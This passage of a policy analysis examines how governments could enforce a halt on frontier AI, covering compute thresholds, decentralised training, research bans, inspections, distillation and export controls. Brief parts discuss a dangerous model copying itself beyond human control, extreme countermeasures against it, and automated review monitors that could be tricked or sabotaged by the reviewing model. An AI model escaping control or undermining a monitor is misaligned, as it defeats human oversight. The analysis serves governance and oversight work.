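The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining. The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covered 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It tracked how little compute a model needed to match abilities that other models had already reached. The sixtyfold figure also depends on giving some levels of ability more weight than others. Taking the median instead produced 16.

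Other estimates fall in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, but its results for three families of models range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Ho, gives a best guess of ten and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

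| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Time for a tenfold fall | Time to go from 10,000 chips to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 6.5 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.7 years |

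Ho thinks the main problem is a lack of good data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Fitting a line through results from only a few models has produced absurd rates of progress, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, so measured progress may exceed real progress.

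The times in the table assume that the yearly rate stays constant, that the chips do not improve and that eight of them have enough memory for the job. Better chips would shorten the times. The calculation also treats the dangerous level of ability as fixed, although better defences against hacking or disease might raise it.

The assumption of a constant rate is the most doubtful, because a halt might slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. The first change was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. The second change was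 a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

If most innovations work like this, a developer limited to small runs would gain less from them. Researchers might also struggle to find new ones, since the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Ho calculates that the paper's results imply a fall of about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take almost three years, and going from 10,000 chips to 8 would take almost nine.

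Ho is not convinced, because the paper extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Models had also improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason. Some of that data comes from stronger models. In an early example of this technique, called distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

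Under a halt, distillation would help other developers catch up with existing models but could not by itself take them much further. So if governments acted before anyone had trained a dangerous model, the limit would probably weaken at less than the sixtyfold rate. AI systems that did research themselves could push the rate up again, even if they ran only on permitted chips.

Even at the slow rate, governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ within about two years to keep blocking the same abilities, and each reduction would forbid a larger amount of harmless work. Barnett thinks that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research.

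### Training spread over many sites

A training run can be split across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, which combines several data centres, from decentralised training, which pools computers from many contributors. Companies have trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. These data centres are large, so inspectors could probably find them. Decentralised training is harder to police because each contributor may have only a few chips.

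By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But their compute had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030, mainly because organisers would struggle to gather enough computers. Training also becomes less efficient as more participants join, and with 10,000 it might need six times as much compute for the same result.

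Such projects could break a strict limit long before they caught up with the frontier. The largest had used up to 6×10²³ FLOP, more than half of what the draft treaty would allow. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 20 times the treaty's limit. Fewer people might volunteer, however, if taking part were a crime.

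A state would not need volunteers to get around a compute limit. Rahman simulated training on groups of chips too small to trigger monitoring, and found that together they could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The largest runs would cost billions of dollars, which MIRI calls unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model.

Governments could respond by restricting the memory or size of unmonitored groups of chips and tracking more of the chips that go into them. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of traffic, though Barnett thinks a competent adversary might avoid detection. A large secret project would also need many people to buy, install and maintain its equipment, and any of them might report it. A lower size limit would also burden honest owners, because it would bring inspectors into more universities and small companies.

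### Longer inference

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that officials who rely on a training compute limit may underestimate what a model can do, because the limit does not count longer inference. They could count inference as well, but they would not know in advance how long each user would run the model.

Monitors may also find it hard to tell training from inference, because developers now train many models by having them attempt a task repeatedly and rewarding the best attempts. Producing those attempts is itself inference, and in INTELLECT-2, a decentralised project of this kind, it used about four times as much compute as updating the model. An inspector who saw mostly inference might therefore be looking at a training run.

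Barnett sees a partial remedy in the system's existing monitoring of large groups of chips, which users will need if a model becomes dangerous only after a great deal of inference. This would not help if a few minutes on a small server were enough to make the model dangerous, or if better methods reduced the inference needed.

### Containing a finished model

A dangerous model is far harder to contain than to prevent, because it can run on a few chips, and searches for hidden sites begin to fail when the sites are as small as about 10,000 chips. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help to build such a system, and models that someone could modify to do either. A company might therefore create one while trying only to automate its own research. People would probably disagree about the danger, and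 the company would have a strong incentive to keep using the model.

Barnett thinks a government should then, at a minimum, monitor everything the developer runs and watch for attempts to take the weights out of the building. These measures may come too late if someone has already copied the weights. If the developer has shared them with only a few people, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that no other copies exist. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on unmonitored chips, preventing its use is effectively impossible.

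The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computers and copy itself without human help. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, examined extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett notes that even these might fail, for instance because some data centres are shielded. They would also do enormous damage, so leaders would probably hesitate to use them until the model had already caused great harm.

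### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one. Four are reversible: someone might learn to defeat chip monitoring, AI companies might gain too much political influence, states might refuse international inspections, and governments might fail to deter violations. Better technology or a change of policy could fix these.

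Six others would be difficult to reverse. Governments might lose track of existing or new chips, distributed training might improve, or restrictions on research might fail. Society might come to depend on AI, or the balance of power might change so that an agreement would need more countries. Barnett rates the remaining five as almost impossible to undo: algorithmic progress, new approaches such as longer inference, and the development of a dangerous model, its release, or the release of one that can act autonomously.

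Nobody knows exactly what number of untracked chips or amount of algorithmic progress would be too much, so Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs of trouble. This reasoning could justify almost any precaution, but a chip register costs little compared with a halt, and it would help enforce existing export controls even if the government later decided against a halt.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

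The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this objection and adds that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. A little extra training could therefore give an existing model a dangerous skill, while a very large training run might produce a harmless weather-forecasting model.

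Supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is an indirect measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that thresholds let officials intervene before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a finished model come later and cannot cover every possible risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also supports thresholds because they can trigger a risk assessment before a training run starts.

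The reply works well when crossing a threshold only leads to an inspection. If officials examine a harmless weather model, its developer loses some time and can then continue. Under a strict ban, the same mistake would stop useful work, so a government would need a way to grant exceptions. Neither kind of threshold catches a dangerous model that needs little compute. Hooker's objection is a good reason to watch smaller models for dangerous abilities too, but not to ignore the largest training runs, which are still the most likely source of abilities that no model has had before.

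The relationship between compute and danger will keep changing, so someone must be able to revise the threshold quickly. The European Commission can already update the figure in the AI Act without passing a new law. A similar power over a ban's threshold would let officials outlaw, at short notice, training that companies had already paid for. Companies would probably demand advance warning and a right of appeal, which would slow down the revisions.

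## Detecting forbidden research

Better training methods weaken a compute limit, so a halt meant to last for years would have to restrict research as well as chips. For example, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better, took 30.8 million hours on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but if the figures are roughly right, a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Meta's model and allowed DeepSeek's.

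The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable, and possibly on designing better AI chips. Governments might also forbid research that would help people evade the limit, such as better ways to train a model on scattered computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how countries could check that others were obeying such a ban, but does not specify exactly what it would forbid. That matters because inspectors can recognise a forbidden experiment only if the rules describe it clearly.

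Ideas are harder to police than chips, because a new training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can carry across a border in their head. Inspectors would have to look for the people, records and computers that research usually needs.

### How much computing an idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute their inventors had used. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. Capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave a similar result. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. At the rate given in the draft treaty, eight H100s could repeat them in about 80 minutes.

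Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute in total. Several were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors knew the results would match without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method of dividing training across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Most people own fewer than eight H100 chips, but Scher knows of no way to reliably find every group of that size in the world. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

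However, the catalogue counts only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced a method. It leaves out many failed attempts, later tests on larger models, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers say that many ideas work in small experiments but work less well in large models. A hidden laboratory with eight chips might therefore produce a dozen promising methods without knowing which would work in large models. To find out, it would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

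Researchers would also adapt to a cap. They might run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and concentrate on methods that suit small models. Those methods would do most to help people train a dangerous model below the cap.

The compute that inventors use has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But some of this growth may simply reflect how many chips the companies have. Satellite searches also start to become unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, so they might miss a site with 1,000.

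### How many people matter

Estimates of how many people governments would need to watch range from a few thousand, for the technical staff of frontier developers, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Barnett suggests in *The Closing Window* that a state would struggle to recruit the leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing their absence.

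Most researchers would probably stop if their work became a crime. They would risk prison, and their employers would lose investors. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The guess assumes that people believe the authorities will enforce the ban.

Even so, the guess suggests that a ban could delay progress by years despite many people breaking it. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods currently cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the same improvement would take between 10 and 100 years. It would probably take less time, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first and a determined state could employ some of the best people.

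### Searching for secret projects

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms in four groups, some of which only support verification. Eight concern covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first because they are cheap and intrude little on privacy. The model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalty, so the rewards would have to come from elsewhere. Its staff would also need protection from their own state, perhaps through asylum for them and their families.

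Inspectors could interview researchers about their recent work, possibly under the supervision of the researchers' own government to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Interviews cannot prove innocence, but hiding a large project would require many people to tell the same lie repeatedly. Researchers could avoid questioning by moving to a country that refused to cooperate. The CIA and NSA require lie detector tests for all staff, but scientists have not established that the tests work reliably for screening, so they would add little.

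If an interview raised suspicions, inspectors could search offices and computers. Researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments, so there would often be something to find. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, probably in part because a government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating and may find nothing. The risk of finding nothing would be greater with AI, because staff can move or erase files much faster than they can clean a chemical plant.

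To find a forbidden project, intelligence agencies could track unusual hiring or chip rentals and seek informants, as they have done with secret weapons programmes. But AI research is less visible from outside than a nuclear programme. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal laboratory or as customers trying to rent chips for one.

### Watching known laboratories

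Twelve mechanisms apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors. These organisations include today's frontier developers, which could keep selling access to existing models but would have to stop improving them. The simplest mechanism requires at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden work is taking place. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports in a similar way, and face criminal penalties for lying. Such statements would help in an ordinary company but would do little against a group of skilled conspirators.

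Resident auditors could check whether the statements were true. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors in an AI laboratory would have a harder job, because they could read only a small part of the code and a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one.

AI-assisted code review is meant to deal with this. Software would examine all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations to inspectors, so the company could keep most of its trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the software had examined everything and that nobody had tricked it. The reviewing model would also have to be competent and not try to sabotage the inspection.

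Review before publication would stop a forbidden result from spreading. Scher cites the American secrecy rules for nuclear information and patents as precedents. But many computer scientists share their code while still working on it, and they would have to stop doing so for high-risk subjects. Researchers could also submit their plans before they began, which would prevent accidental violations and make it harder to claim ignorance later. Reviewers would sometimes guess wrong, since nobody can fully predict what research will lead to.

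### Checking chips and limiting what models can do

Another five mechanisms apply to chips that their owners have declared. In the most useful one, inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for new methods. A secret laboratory might discover a method on a few hidden chips but need thousands more to exploit it. If it used a monitored data centre, inspectors could find the method in its code. The laboratory could still train on its own hidden chips, but it would lose access to the largest clusters.

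Inspectors could also use automated classifiers to check what people ask models to do and what the models produce. AI companies already use classifiers to detect other forbidden uses, and adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the classifiers covered every relevant chip would be much harder. A small gap could be enough for a secret project, because a model can run on so few chips.

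The last three mechanisms are meant to keep research tools from people doing forbidden research. Governments could stop developers from training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on research tests. This would probably make models much less useful to ordinary programmers. It would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Companies could also protect the weights of existing models and keep their best methods secret. A new illegal project would then have to start from published work, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

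### Which violators inspectors would catch

An established company would be the easiest to police. Inspectors know where it is, its staff can report it, and its owners have a lot to lose. Most of the methods for monitoring declared laboratories and chips depend on such cooperation.

Lone academics and small groups are too numerous to watch closely, and some could work on chips that nobody has registered. But many people who defied a ban on principle would probably want others to read their results. Inspectors could search published papers for those results, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research. Researchers who kept their work secret would probably make slow progress. The main danger is that one of them might find an entirely new approach that needed little compute.

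A covert state project is the most serious problem, because a government can hide a data centre, punish informants and keep foreign inspectors out. Whistleblowers and spies would be the most likely to expose it. Barnett adds that innocent states may refuse to open classified research programmes or military data centres to inspectors. Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest challenge and is unsure how well countries could verify a research ban.

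### The cost to honest researchers

Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers to persecute opponents, suppress legitimate research or spy on people more than the ban requires. The risk is small for whistleblower channels but much greater for the strictest measures, which might require researchers to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that record what they do.

Automated review would protect privacy only if it made very few mistakes. If 30,000 researchers each submitted code five times a day, and the software wrongly flagged one submission in a thousand, inspectors would have 150 false alarms a day to investigate. Each investigation could expose an innocent person's unpublished work.

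The harm to academic freedom would go beyond the projects that officials rejected. A doctoral student might avoid a question about how models learn because approval could take months. As with secrecy, some of the lost research would be on safety. In the United States, free-speech law would make compulsory review before publication hard to defend.

A government could reduce these burdens by applying the strictest rules only to companies with large clusters and leaving universities mostly alone. Barnett's catalogue suggests that this would leave much research loosely controlled, because about half the innovations needed no more compute than a well-equipped university department might have. Starting with the companies would still be reasonable, because they can test an idea at scale and put it to use quickly.

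### When AI does the research

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project might then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would not have to recruit well-known experts or trust many people to stay silent, so whistleblower rewards and interviews would be much less effective. Reading everything a model writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything an employee writes, but inspectors could do this only on computers they knew about.

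METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has investigated how far this change has gone at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

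People still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs of this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher who said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

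A research ban introduced now could therefore still work mainly by restricting people. That may not last. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

METR's findings also expose a weakness in another of Scher's mechanisms, testing models for improvements that permitted work cannot explain. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, yet its estimate of the acceleration on those benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. If a doubling is this hard to measure from inside a company, an inspector who tests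 only released models could easily miss a small secret project.

### METR's access and an inspector's

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require the researchers to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of model architecture, but they may say publicly whether they think the removal was justified.

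Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. It also resembles resident inspection at American nuclear plants, which must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. But nuclear inspectors have this access by law, whereas METR has it because Anthropic agreed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the company can revoke METR's authority at will, and that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies. METR acknowledges the ties, and disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

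The acceleration study began in August, before the October announcement, and gave Anthropic more control. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline requests for information and redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Midway through the study, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

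An inspector enforcing a research ban would need much the same information as METR about what the chips had been doing, and could not let the company cancel the check. The inspector would also need to arrive unannounced, choose which records to examine and keep the right to return after an unfavourable report. METR could work without most of these powers because Anthropic had invited it in and was not trying to hide a forbidden project.

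Inside access is still valuable. Brinsa reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below twofold in its public risk report in August, but wrote in the private version that the true figure was plausibly higher. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have established from the public report alone.

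A rival government would want to see the evidence, since it would have little reason to trust the judgement of an American non-profit. But the evidence might include the methods the ban was supposed to contain. Code review software that reported only violations might avoid this problem, if both governments trusted it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. It is easier to tell whether a laboratory has run a forbidden experiment than whether its models are safe, but only if governments can first agree on which experiments to forbid.

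## Rival states and the cost of stopping alone

A national halt does not bind developers in other countries. Critics argue that the leading country would lose its advantage, that money and researchers would move abroad, and that a rival would build the dangerous system anyway. A country that stopped alone would then suffer these losses and be hardly any safer. Supporters of a halt reply that followers get much of their progress from the leader, so a pause by the leader would slow them too.

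### The case against stopping first

The United States and China both treat AI as a source of military and economic strength. An American government that believed its companies were six months ahead would expect a unilateral year-long halt to wipe out their lead. After halting, it would also have less to bargain with, since it could no longer offer to stop in return for a promise from China.

Researchers might leave as well. In 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells, the biologist Roger Pedersen moved from California to Cambridge in England, where the rules were more favourable. AI researchers would find such a move harder because they need so many chips. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a halt that covered their foreign data centres would leave emigrants with few places to do frontier work.

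If a government stops AI research alone, some of the dangers it fears could still come from abroad. A system that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai could harm Americans as much as one that escaped in San Francisco, and a criminal can use a foreign open-weight model as easily as a domestic one. A government worried mainly about jobs has less to lose by acting alone, because it can restrict AI in its own schools and hospitals whatever other countries build.

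### What followers get from the leader

A company that is behind can learn what works from the leader. It can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, download its open models and train on the answers of its closed ones. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to make its own discoveries.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after *T* months, where

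*T* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *δ* is 13% and *u* is 3.9, the follower needs 1.59 ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months, to catch up. If the follower had been keeping pace six months behind, the leader can stop for about twice the length of its lead before the follower catches up.

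Gan took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then worked backwards to the share of the follower's progress that these implied came from diffusion. That share was 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. Because these figures are derived from a judgement about timing, they do not prove that followers depend on the leader this much. Testing that would require looking at how followers build their models.

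### Open weights and distillation

AI capabilities cross borders most easily through open-weight models, and in both directions. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and American developers could keep building on them during an American halt unless the law forbade it. Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have also been gaining users in the United States, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

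Distillation works even when the leader keeps its weights secret. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words and parts of words) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They say the companies shared subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers that hid the customer's identity. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development.

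Some of the advisory's details look careless. It dates DeepSeek's copying for the R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

China's foreign ministry denied the accusation and attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the commerce ministry called distillation a common technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July, saying they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

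That exchange comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese government, which steers its laboratories without owning them, encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to copy American models.

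AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. An American company can therefore strengthen a rival's armed forces without selling them anything.

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

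Events in November 2026 give some support to both views. Z.AI missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI instead released a smaller model and said a new design let that model match others three to four times its size. If that is true, the company can also make substantial progress by itself.

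If the leader paused, its existing models would probably stay on sale, so followers could keep learning from them through distillation. They would approach the leader's level and then slow down, whereas a block would slow them while they were still far behind.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies soon found ways around the rules. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* says that companies bought chips through intermediaries and that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, rented Nvidia A100s through third parties. The estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 suggests that this evasion has grown into a large trade.

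The rules themselves had gaps. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, American officials focused too much on how fast chips could exchange data, a specification that manufacturers could understate or adjust after the sale. They also underestimated how far a developer could get with many weaker chips. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced processor than the controls were supposed to let China make.

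Renting chips was easier than smuggling them because it was legal. For nearly twenty years the US government had held that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives voted in January 2026 to change this, but the bill still had to pass the Senate. Meanwhile, Chinese companies used chips elsewhere in Asia. The *New York Times* reported that one operator ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

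The Commerce Department's export-control bureau then issued a rule, without waiting for Congress, to stop companies from avoiding the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export law. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

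At the computing rate used in the draft treaty, 760 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore leaves enough computing power for research and modest training runs but not for frontier ones. It counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by dividing a large run between buildings on the same network. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts some American-owned buyers.

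Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The prediction dates from a week after the rule took effect, and a company that obtained licences or stayed below the threshold would lose less. Still, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the US government and their American competitors.

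If American developers halted their research and stopped buying chips, Nvidia would have more to sell abroad. A government that stopped alone would therefore need to keep its export controls, and perhaps tighten them, to avoid speeding up its rivals.

### How far behind China is

The lowest recent estimate of China's lag is about 90 days, from a person who spoke to Reuters about the pause in code-breaking research. The AI Futures Project estimates four to eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the new restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, earlier estimated 18 months.

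The estimates differ partly because conditions have changed since Scharre made his. They may also be based on different comparisons. American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves or share them with only a few customers, so comparing public models can make the gap look smaller than it is.

The US government cannot confidently plan a year-long halt without knowing whether the lead is closer to three months or nine. If diffusion gave the leader twice its nominal lead, as in Gan's six-month example, a three-month lead would allow a halt of about six months, and a nine-month lead would allow about 18 months.

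### What a lone pause would achieve

Gan also simulated how a lone pause affects the risk of catastrophe. The simulation starts from a deliberately high 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing throughout, reduces this to 29%. But Gan assumes that the first country to develop AI better than any human scientist also ends the danger from the other country's project, for example by using its AI for defence.

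If the follower's project stays dangerous after the leader has finished, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk is also 94% if the leader keeps racing but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. Pausing and sharing together reduce it to 47%. A country that stopped alone would therefore have a strong reason to give its safety research to its rival.

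Some ways of slowing down could make matters worse. Gan modelled a rule requiring developers to do their research with an older model, much like Amodei's proposed waiting period. In the model, the rule reduces the risk from 75% to 68% when only the leader is considered, but raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when a rival is racing. The rule slows the leader most in the last stage, when models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to catch up. Limiting research to 5% of the leader's compute throughout and devoting 25% to safety reduces the global risk to 41%, though this again assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger.

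### When cheating pays

If both countries stop together, neither has to give up its position, but each has to consider whether the other will cheat. A simple game shows this problem, in which states A and B each choose to halt or race. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

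Without monitoring, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both halted.

Now suppose the states agree to halt, and B has a chance *p* of discovering a secret project by A in time to respond. If B discovers it, B starts racing too. A gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it is caught, for an average of 4 − 3*p*. A gets 3 by complying, so it does better on average by cheating when *p* is below one third.

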